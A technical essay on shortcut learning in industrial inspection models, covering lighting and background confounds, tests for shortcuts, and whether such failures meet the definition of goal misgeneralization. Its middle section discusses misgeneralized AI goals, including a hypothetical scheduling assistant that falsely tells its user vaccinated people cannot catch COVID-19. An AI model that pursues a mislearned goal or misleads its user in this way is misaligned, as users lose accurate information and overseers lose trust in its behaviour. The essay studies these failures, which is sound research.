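On the altered images, RD4AD did no better than guessing. With its threshold set to miss 2% of defective parts, it passed 2.0% of good parts, down from 44.7%. The real changes harmed three of these four detectors much less, so the simulation may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary change of lighting.

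Lighting can't have been a cue for the label here, because most of the detectors trained only on good parts, and those that also needed defects, such as GLASS, made artificial ones from the same good images. Baitieva and colleagues blame the detectors' basic design, which looks for minimal deviations from the training data. They show detectors marking large areas of defect-free parts as defective after a change of shadow, colour, camera angle or background.

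These pictures support the idea that the detectors react to any change, but they are only examples. The AUROC can't show whether this is true, because the test mixed images with different alterations. A good part in heavy shadow might score higher than a defective part with slightly altered colours, even if the detector could still find defects under either alteration. Blur and noise could also have hidden small defects.

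Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, avoided some of this confusion by scoring each lighting condition separately. They tested INP-Former, a recent detector, on MVTec AD 2, a dataset of the same scenes photographed under several lights. Its AUROC averaged 68.2 in regular light, 69.3 in overexposed images and 64.2 in underexposed ones. A uniform shift in the underexposed scores would not have changed their AUROC, so the drop suggests that defects were harder to find in those images.

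The lighting may also have shifted the scores as a whole. With all conditions pooled, the AUROC was only 63.4, lower than in any of the four conditions that covered all eight products. But each product had only 4 to 12 good images per condition, and the detector performed poorly even in regular light.

More direct evidence for a reaction to change comes from Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*. They altered the brightness, contrast, colour and background of good images and recorded how a network's description of each patch moved. The 32 main directions of movement form a matrix V. If r is the difference between a patch's description and the one the detector expects, then

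f = ‖VVᵀr‖² / ‖r‖²

is the share of that difference that lies in these directions. For good patches in the blade photographs, the share was 40% when conditions had not changed, 44% under different lighting and 52% against a different background. A random set of 32 directions would contain about 4%.

Removing these directions raised the AUROC on the blades from 86.7 to 91.0. On each of two benchmarks without changes in lighting or background, it rose by only 0.7 points, as one would expect if the detector had been mistaking such changes for defects. However, real defects moved the descriptions in the same directions to almost the same extent (42.0%, compared with 42.1% for good patches), so the direction of a single patch's response doesn't show whether a lighting change or a defect caused it.

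### Steel links on a rotating fixture

*From Lab to Factory* (Hönel and Nordqvist, 2025) describes an industrial project in which a robot turned forged steel coupling links in front of a camera. The camera took about 120 images of each link, and both the link and the background reflected the flash. The researchers used 3,424 images of good links to train CS-Flow, a detector that estimates how likely an image's features are among good parts. Its AUROC of 0.871 looked respectable, but it often gave its highest anomaly scores to the background instead of the dents and scratches.

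Hönel and Nordqvist called this a "Husky–Snow" problem, after a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. When they blacked out the background and retrained the detector, the AUROC fell to 0.802, which they took as evidence that the detector had been using background shortcuts.

But CS-Flow had no defective images to learn from, so it could not have learned that a certain background meant "defective". The background could have raised its AUROC only if it differed between the good and defective test images. It may have differed, because the plant collected damaged links over an extended period, but the paper doesn't compare the backgrounds. The new detector also often gave high scores to the plain black area, which contained no cue.

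Hönel and Nordqvist also suggest that, because the link appears at many angles, the detector may have learned a blurred average of its positions, making any single image look wrong. This explanation fits better, since the high scores roughly covered the places where the link usually is. When Hönel and Nordqvist used only front-facing images, the AUROC was 0.909 and the high scores were often close to the defect, though this was also an easier test. GLASS reached 0.941 on images with the link cut out and centred, and gave no scores to the background. CS-Flow reached only 0.867 on the same images, so centring alone did not solve the problem.

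The researchers also ran a controlled test on photographs of cables from MVTec AD. They trained CS-Flow on upright cables, then added rotated copies of good images to the test set. CS-Flow flagged every rotated copy, and its AUROC was 0.631. When the training set also included rotated images, the AUROC was about 0.94. They rotated only good images, so hidden defects can't explain the false alarms. This is the clearest case of a detector treating a change as a defect, although the cable's orientation changed rather than the lighting.

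### Connectors under four lights

*Dual-Branch Network via Multiple Illumination-Aware Representation Learning for Steel Surface Defect Classification* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies 687 shiny steel USB connectors, each photographed with light from four directions. Its heatmap for an earlier classifier, FOMI, marks a bright reflection and misses the defect. This might look like a lighting shortcut.

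The direction of the light was easy to detect in the images. The part of Oh and colleagues' network trained to identify it was right 97.2% of the time. But every connector appeared under all four lights, so the direction of the light, unlike the phone in the shampoo-bottle experiment, couldn't predict the label.

FOMI's errors suggest that it confused reflections and defects. It correctly classified only 63.0% of "bright line" defects, which resemble reflections, compared with 86% to 95% of the other classes. Oh and colleagues' network, which averages features across the four lights, correctly classified 82.3% of bright lines. Averaging helps because a reflection moves with the lamp while a defect stays in place.

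This supports the explanation that the model has learned the right kind of feature but can't always distinguish it. It doesn't rule out the possibility that reflections in certain places on the connector happened to accompany certain defects. Covering the reflection in an image and checking whether the model's output changed would have tested this, but the paper reports no such check. The training and test images also used the same four lights, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a lamp changes.

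### What a plant would need to record

The most useful test is to photograph the same good and defective parts under both the old and the new light, then count the errors in all four cells of the table above. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) does something similar with ten programmed lighting conditions. The number of parts matters because a model that misses none of 60 defective parts could still have a true miss rate of almost 5% at the 95% confidence level.

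The plant should keep each image's raw score and verdict, along with the threshold. An AUROC for each lighting condition would show whether the scores still separate good parts from defective ones, but it can't replace error counts at the working threshold. One detector in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) had an average AUROC of 0.974 but caught only 70.7% of small point defects. Across three training runs, that share ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while the AUROC barely changed.

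Someone should also note whether a person can see the defect in the new image, and whether the training set contained that kind of defect. The first note would identify defects hidden by the lighting, and the second would have separated the open marks on the bottles from the effect of poor exposure. On the production line, inspectors need to recheck a sample of the parts the model passes, because otherwise most misses will go unrecorded.

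Finally, the plant needs a record of the lamp, exposure, camera and date for every training image, alongside its label. If good and defective parts were photographed under the same mix of lighting, the light could not have been a cue. Otherwise, the plant can use the record to find missing combinations, such as defective parts in dim light, and photograph those first.

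## Whether inspection shortcuts meet the definition of goal misgeneralization

A record of lamps and cameras can show which cues were available to a model. It can't show whether a model that used one of them was competently pursuing the wrong objective or had simply never learned to inspect. To count a shortcut as goal misgeneralization, one has to accept four premises:

1. The model remains competent when the cue and the intended feature come apart.
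2. Its verdicts then fit a rival rule.
3. It could still have done the intended task.
4. Following such a rule counts as pursuing an objective.

The labels must also have been correct. Otherwise the fault lies in the feedback, as it partly did with the pharmaceutical vials.

Shah and colleagues accept the conclusion for image classifiers in general. Their appendix reinterprets four published cases, in which networks detected rulers instead of tumours, the hospital instead of pneumonia, smiles instead of criminality (in a study they don't endorse) and snow instead of wolves. None of these cases comes from a factory. The inspection cases worth testing are the bottle classifier that sorted photographs by phone, the casting classifier that responded to both pinholes and signs of the mould, the exhaust-weld classifier whose heatmap lay in the wrong place, and D2Neighbors, the anomaly detector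 that missed more defects after the resizing software changed.

### What the model stays competent at

The CoinRun agent's skill at clearing obstacles was clearly separate from its choice of where to go. Langosco and colleagues say that, in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. They also note that goal misgeneralization can resemble supervised models' use of unreliable features, since both involve competent behaviour that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. But a classifier outputs one label per image and has no environment to move through, so it has no skill comparable to clearing obstacles that could remain intact while its goal is wrong.

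Shah and colleagues list "image feature detection" as the capability that survives the distribution shift in all four of their image classifiers. This is too broad to be much use, because almost any trained network can still detect features of some kind after a shift, and a network that detects rulers can't necessarily detect tumours.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses the ruler case to show how hard it is to tell the two kinds of failure apart. A network that has learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy will do badly at identifying malignant tumours in more varied images, which looks like a loss of ability to anyone who sees only its score.

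A narrower version of the premise, that the model does some specific and difficult task well after the shift, is easier to test. The bottle classifier met this condition, since it sorted photographs almost perfectly by the phone that took them, using differences that people can barely see. Nobody tested the casting and weld models after a shift. D2Neighbors still caught 74% of defective parts after the software change, so it kept part of its original ability, but it did no other task well.

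### Which rule the verdicts fit

Any set of verdicts fits some rule, even if that rule is just "give these verdicts". Shah and colleagues therefore require the model in each of their own examples to achieve a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task.

Sorting bottles by phone passes this test. After biased training, in which each phone appeared with only one manufacturer, ResNet34 made the errors expected if it sorted bottles by phone but not if it sorted them by printing.

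The casting classifier's 100% test accuracy is consistent with at least three rules: classifying parts by the pinholes, by the mould, or by both. Posada-Moreno and colleagues reported no test on parts that would tell these rules apart.

For the welds, the only evidence of a rival rule is a Grad-CAM heatmap of one misclassified part, and newer work gives another reason to distrust it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to two networks that classify defect patterns on silicon wafers, each with a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across classes) of about 90%. The heatmaps' average correlation with the defects' positions was 0.04 for one network and 0.02 for the other, and the two networks' heatmaps of the same image rarely highlighted even the same quarter of it. The paper concludes that such heatmaps reflect the particular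 network more than the image. Both networks might have been using something other than the defects, but heatmaps that miss the defect are evidently common even when a classifier does well, so one such heatmap from a weld is little evidence of a shortcut.

The casting study is less vulnerable to this problem because it checked each concept's effect on the "defective" score in addition to using heatmaps.

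D2Neighbors flags an image if it lies too far from the stored images. This formula fits its verdicts exactly, but the engineers wrote it, so it isn't a rival rule that training happened to select. Its ability to compute distances correctly is also unsurprising.

### Whether the model could still do the intended task

This premise separates goal misgeneralization from a capability failure. It is the hardest to establish because a network that had learned to recognise phones and nothing about printing would make the same errors as one that had learned both but relied on the phone. Jackson and colleagues write that recognising the camera is enough for perfect training accuracy "whilst learning nothing about the task itself". If that was literally true of their network, Shah and colleagues' definition might exclude it. But Jackson and colleagues were describing what the shortcut makes possible,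 and they didn't measure what the network had learned.

Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if it can be quickly tuned to do it, and an example in their appendix shows what this could mean for a classifier. An assistant books flights by scoring each one as θ · φ, where φ lists the flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and θ holds the weight of each. The user wants cheap daytime flights with no stops, which corresponds to weights of (−1, −5, −3). The assistant instead learned (1, −5, 2), which fits the user's past choices equally well but favours expensive night flights. It is still capable of booking the right flights, because changing two of its weights would make it do so, but it is not capable of finding the flight with the fewest daytime connections, because none of its three features records that.

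Most image classifiers have the same structure in their last layer. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer computes

score = w · φ(x) + b

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. This suggests a test, called last-layer retraining:

1. Freeze every layer except the last, so that φ can't change.
2. Collect a counterexample set, in which the cue no longer predicts the label.
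3. Discard w and b, and fit new ones to the counterexample set.
4. Measure accuracy on further images in which the cue and the intended feature are separate.

The invented ink-line classifier might have two features, c, which is 1 when a part has a crack, and k, which is 1 when it has an ink line. If the score is c + 4k − 2 and a positive score means "defective", a cracked part with ink scores 3, while a cracked part without ink scores −1 and passes. Retraining on cracked parts without ink and good parts with ink might change the score to 4c − 2, which catches both cracked parts. But if the network never learned to detect cracks, it has no feature c, and no choice of weights on its features will help.

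#### What the test has shown elsewhere

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced this procedure mainly as a remedy. One of its benchmarks, Waterbirds, pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) show a bird against the "wrong" background. Retraining the last layer on a set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background raised worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination the network handled worst, from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where a network has to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

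These networks had evidently learned the intended feature but given it too little weight. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The researchers calculated this average by weighting the combinations as in the training data, where the background is a useful clue, so an engineer who looked only at an ordinary held-out test would have rejected the better model.

As far as anyone has reported, the cue matched the label perfectly in the bottle and casting cases, so the experiments with no counterexamples in training are more relevant. When every training bird had a matching background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. But the same network reached 94% when the researchers put the birds on plain grey, almost the same as a network trained with balanced backgrounds (94.7%).

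Kirichenko and colleagues had started from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, which may already have contained good features for birds, so they also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify. The bottom half, which was supposed to determine the label, was one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer still let them classify the bottom half well for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of training pictures, retraining worked well for all three.

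When a cue correlates perfectly with the intended feature, whether the model keeps the intended ability depends on how much harder the feature is to learn than the cue. This is a problem for inspection, where the intended feature may be a hairline crack and the cue a thick line of ink.

Retraining can also recover only part of an ability. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard network classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

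#### Work since 2025

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the benefit of the method depends on the balance of the groups in the new set of images. When the new set had the same balance as the training set, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training. Earlier researchers had found that retraining helped even when the new images came from the same unbalanced mix as the training images, which some called a "free lunch", but the methods behind that result turned out to be balancing the groups implicitly. The experiments didn't support Hill and colleagues' initial hypothesis that training squeezes the features of each class together around the majority group and that retraining on fresh images undoes the resulting bias.

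For a factory, retraining on another thousand ordinary images would leave the shortcut in place and would not show what the network could do. The new images have to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Hill and colleagues also state that the method succeeds only if the network has learned both features during ordinary training and its last layer relies too heavily on the wrong one. This assumption makes the method useful as a test.

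*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for this kind of robustness, and *A²* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. *A²* criticises methods like this for acting only after the cue has entered the network's features, and changes the input instead. Changing the input may be a better remedy, but a test of retained ability has to leave the features alone, because retraining the network on cleaner input measures what a different network can learn.

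#### Nobody seems to have tried it on an inspection model

No one appears to have published a case of retraining an inspection model's last layer on a counterexample set. Hill and colleagues' benchmarks consist of bird images, celebrities' faces, online comments and pairs of sentences.

As a remedy at Faurecia, El Houd and colleagues also put a new classifier on top of an unchanged network. But that classifier received only three numbers instead of the full list of features, and there is no sign that its training images separated a cue from the defect. Its higher accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network had information about the weld itself or only about something that accompanied it.

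The test would have been easy to run in the bottle study, because its full dataset includes roughly 1,100 photographs of the phone and manufacturer combinations that the biased training set left out. A researcher could freeze the biased ResNet34, fit a new last layer to equal numbers of photographs from each combination, and test the model on other photographs. The researcher would have to keep some photographs of the original combinations out of the first round of training, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images gives worse results.

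An accuracy close to the 97.4% achieved by the network trained on balanced data would show that the printing was still recoverable. A result near 50% would be harder to interpret, because the information might still be present in an earlier layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, and because Shah and colleagues' definition also allows brief retraining of the whole network.

The test also needs a control, because Jackson and colleagues' networks had all trained on everyday photographs before training on bottles. If a new last layer worked equally well on a network that had never trained on bottles, the ability would have come from the everyday photographs. That would still satisfy the definition, but it would weaken the claim that the network learned the printing and then did not use it.

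The printing is probably at least partly recoverable, but this is a guess from indirect evidence. After biased training, AlexNet and VGG16 scored slightly higher than a rule based only on the phone should, so the printing may have had some influence on their outputs. With balanced data, ResNet34 learned to distinguish the manufacturers quickly, though not as quickly as the phones. The gap in difficulty may therefore be closer to the gap between two pairs of digits than to the gap between digits and trucks.

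The evidence for the casting classifier is better. Posada-Moreno and colleagues found the pinhole concept in the layer just before the output, whose features last-layer retraining uses, so the network had learned something about pinholes. But each test image was a square tiled with copies of the same pinhole, and a single small pinhole in a real photograph may produce a much weaker signal.

D2Neighbors has no trained last layer. But the blurring filter shows that a small adjustment was enough to restore the intended ability.

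### Whether following a rule is pursuing an objective

Even a successful retraining test would not settle the dispute over what "goal" means. Shah and colleagues base their approach on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. On their view, if a classifier's verdicts amount to solving the task "name the phone", naming the phone is a goal consistent with its behaviour. They count misgeneralization by models that internally search for ways to satisfy an objective as only one type of goal misgeneralization.

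*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a more demanding kind of goal. A system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Nothing suggests that an inspection classifier predicts what will happen to a part after its verdict, or chooses the verdict to bring about a particular outcome. Without such a goal, its shortcuts would not count as goal misgeneralization by this standard.

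But requiring a system to plan might also exclude the CoinRun agent, the standard laboratory example of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained it with an algorithm that includes no explicit planning, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how much such agents plan implicitly. Ngo and colleagues still cite the CoinRun work as an example of goal misgeneralization, which they define as behaviour that competently advances the wrong high-level goal. Someone who rejects the bottle classifier because it doesn't plan would have to explain why the CoinRun agent is different.

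One difference that doesn't depend on planning is that the CoinRun agent takes many actions in a row, while a classifier acts once per image. The agent reaches the end of levels with different obstacles, so "go right" summarises a lot of varied behaviour. For a single decision, any fixed rule maximises some reward, because a reward can be defined as giving exactly the answers the rule gives. Langosco and colleagues' comparison between a goal-directed agent and a "device" with a table of responses is therefore of little use here, since "the classifier's goal is to identify the phone" and "the classifier goes by the phone" predict the same verdicts.

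#### Harm from competence

The argument that competence makes a wrong goal more dangerous depends on what the system can do. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that keeps booking restaurant tables and falsely tells its user that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. An inspection classifier can't persuade people or act to enforce its decisions. The direct harm from each error is one wrong label, although a defective part passed by mistake may go into a car.

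Within that limit, a model that competently follows a shortcut can still do worse than a broken one that guesses. The biased ResNet34 misclassified every iPhone and Samsung photograph of manufacturer 2's bottles, whereas guessing would have been right half the time. If the phones used for the two manufacturers' bottles were completely swapped, its accuracy would be close to zero.

Ngo and colleagues give another practical reason for the distinction. If an agent plans with a biased idea of what is desirable, improving its understanding of the world can make its behaviour worse. The bottle study offers a loose parallel. Jackson and colleagues suggest that AlexNet and VGG16 did slightly better than the other networks after biased training because shrinking the images destroyed some of the fine detail that identified the phone. If so, a sharper camera could strengthen an inspection shortcut.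 However, the networks also differed in design, and the gap was only a few percentage points.

#### Whether anyone can show which goal a model learned

Hadshar objects that the published examples can't show conclusively that a system learned a goal. Researchers observe the system's behaviour, which could have different internal causes. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, concedes much of this in an interview that Hadshar quotes. She says the term is used "maybe more as a shorthand" and says of such a system, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

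Hadshar also reports the reply that the distinction may not matter, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations look like. This reply is persuasive for inspection. A plant needs to know which defective parts a model will pass when the cue and the defect don't occur together. It can find out by testing the model on photographs that show one without the other, and it doesn't have to decide whether the model has a goal.

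However, the reply only covers the cases that someone has separated. "Go by the phone" and "go by the texture that the phone's software leaves" predict the same verdicts on the four phones used in training, but not after an update to that software. "Go by the phone" also gives little basis for predicting verdicts on an unfamiliar phone, as the biased ResNet34's mixed verdicts on Vivo photographs show. Knowing more about the network's internals would help even someone who cares only about behaviour.

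### The verdict on each case

The table uses Shah and colleagues' behavioural reading of a goal:

| Case | Competent after the shift | Fits a rival rule | Could still do the intended task | Goal misgeneralization? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottles, later dataset | Yes, at sorting by phone | Yes | Likely, but untested | Probably |
| Castings | No shift tested | Unclear, several rules fit | Likely | Possibly |
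| Exhaust welds | No shift tested | None identified | Untested | Not shown |
| D2Neighbors after resizing | Partly | No | Yes, with a filter | No |

If a goal requires planning, the answer is no in all four rows.

The verdict of "probably" for the bottle classifier depends on how strictly one reads "quickly tune". Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on a few hundred balanced photographs would very likely teach it to recognize the printing faster than training a new network from scratch, which is enough on a generous reading. But that reading would credit pre-trained networks with almost any visual ability they can pick up quickly. On a stricter reading, the ability must be present in the network's features after biased training, and only the retraining test can show whether it is. The verdict also applies only to the dataset the researchers built. There are no published errors from the original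 project to examine.

The casting classifier is almost the reverse case. There is fairly good evidence that it had learned about pinholes, but none that it would have ignored them. If it gave them enough weight, it would have caught pinholed parts from either mould, and there would have been no failure that could count as goal misgeneralization.

The weld classifier passed a defective part, and an ordinary miss explains that without any second objective.

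D2Neighbors could do the intended task after a small adjustment, so it meets the requirement that Shah and colleagues added to the definition of goal misgeneralization, but it still isn't an example of it. Kauffmann and colleagues trace this kind of fault to the structure of the detector, whereas supervised models mostly fail by exploiting correlations in the data. The engineers specified a distance and the detector kept measuring it correctly, so the failure is closer to a wrongly specified reward than to a correct one that a model misgeneralized.

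## Tests that can expose a shortcut before installation

The casting and exhaust weld cases remained unresolved because nobody had tested those classifiers on parts where the cue and the defect occur separately. A plant can run such a test before it installs a model, but only if it has some idea which cue to test. Good records can help identify one. Heatmaps are popular because they seem to remove the need to suspect a particular cue in advance.

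### Counting labels by camera, shift, lot and fixture

The cheapest test doesn't involve the model at all. For each recorded fact about the training images, such as the camera or the fixture, someone counts how many good and defective parts go with each value. In this invented collection of 1,000 images, two cameras photographed different mixtures:

| | Good | Defective | Share defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
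| Camera A | 180 | 90 | 33% |
| Camera B | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |

A part photographed by camera A is 24 times as likely to be defective as one photographed by camera B, but the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the camera's identity would not show this. Most parts are good under either camera, so the most accurate such rule passes every part and is right 90% of the time, as it would be if both cameras had photographed the same mixture of good and defective parts. It is better to measure accuracy on defective and good parts separately. The rule "camera A means defective" catches 90% of the defective parts and passes 80% of the good ones.

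The smallest count matters most, since a model that passes defective parts because they came from camera B is penalised on only ten images in this collection. The corresponding count in the biased bottle dataset was zero, so a network could fit the labels equally well using either the printing or the phone.

Counts like these would also have exposed the moulds in the casting project if someone had recorded which mould each part came from, but they can't expose a cue that nobody recorded. Delzer and Bender found one by accident in microscope images of tissue from two hospitals. A black bar, which few people would think to record, covered part of a few images, and in their sample it appeared only on healthy tissue.

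A table with many columns will also show some correlations by chance. Among 20 columns unrelated to the label, one will on average pass the usual 5% significance test, so a correlation is a reason to test further but does not yet establish a fault.

### Keeping lots and units together

If a random split puts some photographs of a scratched part in the training set and others in the test set, a model can classify the test images correctly by recognising the part instead of detecting the scratch. The usual remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all images of one part, or of one lot of parts made together, in the same set.

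Bai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *VISION Datasets*, describe a careful version for 14 inspection datasets with about 18,000 images in total. The images came from a crowd-sourcing platform, whose original splits did not always keep training and test data apart. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Remove exact copies.** The software deletes only files that are identical byte for byte. Good parts photographed in the same position can look like duplicates, but a test needs them to measure false alarms.
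2. **Compare the defects.** A network learns to judge how alike two marked defects are, and the similarity of two images is that of their most similar pair of defects. Comparing whole images would drown out small defects.
3. **Link images of the same unit.** Some datasets record serial numbers in their file names, and people identified these by hand.
4. **Divide the data by chains.** If image A is linked to B and B to C, all three form one block, which goes as a whole to training, validation or testing.

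For each type of defect, the researchers kept at most 200 blocks and aimed for 30 in training, 30 in validation and 140 in testing.

The same idea revealed a leak in WM-811K, a public dataset of 811,457 wafer maps. A silicon wafer carries many chips, and its map records each position as empty, working or failed. In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, Kabir Tolani found that the supplied training and test sets shared 92 identical maps, although they had no production lot in common. The leak probably inflated scores only slightly, since 25,519 maps carry a defect label. Tolani removed three pairs of identical maps with conflicting labels, then merged any lots that shared a map. This left 25,513 maps in 7,952 groups.

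A model that does well on a random split and badly on a grouped one may have relied on something specific to the lots it trained on. Mezher and Marble's second batch of mending plates was a test of this kind, and their classifier failed it. Such a failure doesn't identify the cue. A model that doesn't use a shortcut can also lose accuracy if the new lots contain new kinds of defect.

Splitting the data by camera can reveal more. In the biased bottle dataset, each manufacturer's bottles were photographed with two phones, so an engineer could have trained on three phones and tested on the fourth. A network that relied on differences between phones would have had no rule for the new one and would probably have done badly, as ResNet34 did on the Vivo photographs. This test works only if each class was photographed with at least two cameras. Grouping by lot also fails when the cue accompanies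 the defect in every lot, as ink would if inspectors always marked cracked parts.

### Training on the cue alone

Once an engineer suspects that a feature of the images is a shortcut, they can remove everything else and train a new model on what remains. To test the background, for example, they would black out the inspected part. If the new model can still predict the label, the background is available as a shortcut.

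Tolani applied this test to the layout of the wafers, meaning the arrangement of chips regardless of which ones failed. The task was to name one of eight defect patterns, such as a ring of failed chips around the edge. Tolani made four versions of every map:

- Layout-only turns every failed chip into a working one.
- Global-shuffle restores the right number of failed chips but scatters them at random over the wafer.
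- Radial-shuffle also restores how many failed in each of eight concentric rings, and scatters them only within their ring.
- Original leaves the map as it was.

The same design of network trained on each version, with the same grouped splits. Three divisions of the data and three random starting points gave 36 training runs. The table shows the F1 for five of the patterns and the macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all eight:

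| Pattern | Layout-only | Global-shuffle | Radial-shuffle | Original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-Ring | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Donut | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Center | 0.723 | 0.710 | 0.917 | 0.955 |
| Scratch | 0.207 | 0.276 | 0.348 | 0.699 |
| Near-full | 0.051 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.889 |
| Macro-F1, all eight | 0.383 | 0.580 | 0.744 | 0.856 |

A model that guessed each pattern at random, as often as it occurs, would have a precision, recall and F1 equal to that pattern's share of the data. The eight shares add up to 1, so the macro-F1, which is the average of the eight F1 scores, would be 1/8, or 0.125. The layout-only network scored three times that, although its input showed no failed chips. On Edge-Ring, it scored close to the network given the full input.

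The layout is therefore a usable cue, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary wafer classifier uses it. The network that scored 0.383 had only the layout to learn from, while a network trained on the original maps could reach 0.856 and ignore the layout. The ratio of the two scores, 45%, therefore doesn't measure how much layout contributes to normal performance. To find out whether an ordinary classifier uses layout, someone would have to transfer patterns of failed chips onto layouts that rarely go with them and check whether the classifier's predictions follow the pattern or the layout. Tolani calls layout only "possibly" a shortcut and reports no such test.

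A classifier should use the number of failed chips and their distance from the centre, because the number nearly defines Near-full and the distance nearly defines Center and Donut. The later steps are therefore not evidence of shortcuts. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the test restores the information, because layout, number and distance are partly redundant.

Tolani let the same layouts appear in both training and test data to measure how much the layouts could predict. A plant that expects new products would also want a test set whose layouts don't appear in the training data.

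Some cues, such as the texture left by a phone's software, are hard to isolate because they cover the whole picture. To test for this texture, an engineer could train a cue-only model on small squares of empty background, since networks in the bottle study could identify the phone from squares only 32 pixels wide. If the model does no better than guessing, the texture is less likely to be a shortcut, although a different type of network might still pick it up.

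### Building a counterexample set

The most direct test of a finished model uses images that contain only the cue or only the defect. For the ink line, these would be good parts with ink and cracked parts without it. The best version of the test uses pictures of the same part with and without ink, because any change in the verdict must then come from whatever changed between the two pictures.

An ordinary held-out test rarely does this job. If a share ε of parts conflicts with the cue, the chance that n randomly chosen parts include none of them is

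(1 − ε)^n

| Share of conflicting parts | 100 parts | 300 parts | 1,000 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Even if a test set includes a conflicting part, the accuracy score gives little warning of a shortcut. Misclassifying one part in 1,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

How many counterexamples a plant needs depends on what it wants to prove. Suppose the model's true miss rate on cracked parts without ink is p. If the parts are independent, the chance that it misses none of n is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

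(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a model misses none of n conflicting parts, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 with ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. A bound of 1% therefore requires 300 parts if the model misses none, or 473 if it misses one. If one part in a thousand is naturally conflicting, a plant would have to collect about 300,000 parts to find 300, so it has to make them.

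Exposing a shortcut takes far fewer parts than ruling one out. A model that misses 5% of defective parts would miss three or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so if it misses three of the first ten cracked parts without ink, the engineer can stop testing and look for the cause.

The parts must be independent, though. Three hundred photographs of 30 cracked parts don't count as 300 independent trials if the model tends to classify every photograph of a part the same way. In the worst case, the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

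Where physical parts are scarce, software can add the cue to existing images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for this. They take images that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to class j, the class that went with the cue in training. The score is the share that the model moves to class j once they add the cue:

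score = P( f(x with cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

In this test, a model counts as relying on a cue if its score is above 0.85, and as free of such reliance if its score is below 0.1 for every cue and class. Applying the test to the ink line would mean drawing lines on pictures of parts that the model had passed. The score would then measure false alarms, so an engineer worried about missed cracks would also have to erase lines from pictures of cracked parts. Editing can leave traces, such as an unnaturally smooth patch where the ink was, and the model may react to those.

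A counterexample set tests only the cues its makers thought of. A model could correctly flag 300 ink-free cracked parts and still rely on the fixture that held them.

### What heatmaps can reveal

An engineer can inspect a heatmap without having a particular cue in mind, but the heatmap helps only if it marks what the model actually used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* measured this on wafer maps and on MVTec AD. The software deletes more and more of the image, starting with the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and records the network's confidence in its original verdict. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the image deleted. A low score is good because it means that the network lost confidence early, when only the highest-ranked pixels had been deleted.

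The researchers added two controls. One deletes pixels in random order. The other, RISE, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives higher scores to areas that were visible when the network's confidence was high. Grad-CAM produces the heatmaps for ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which are convolutional networks. For ViT-Tiny, a transformer, Attention Rollout produces the heatmap by combining the attention weights from all the network's layers.

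| Deletion score | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | ViT-Tiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers, usual heatmap | 0.486 | 0.544 | 0.221 |
| Wafers, random order | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.480 |
| Wafers, RISE | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.093 |
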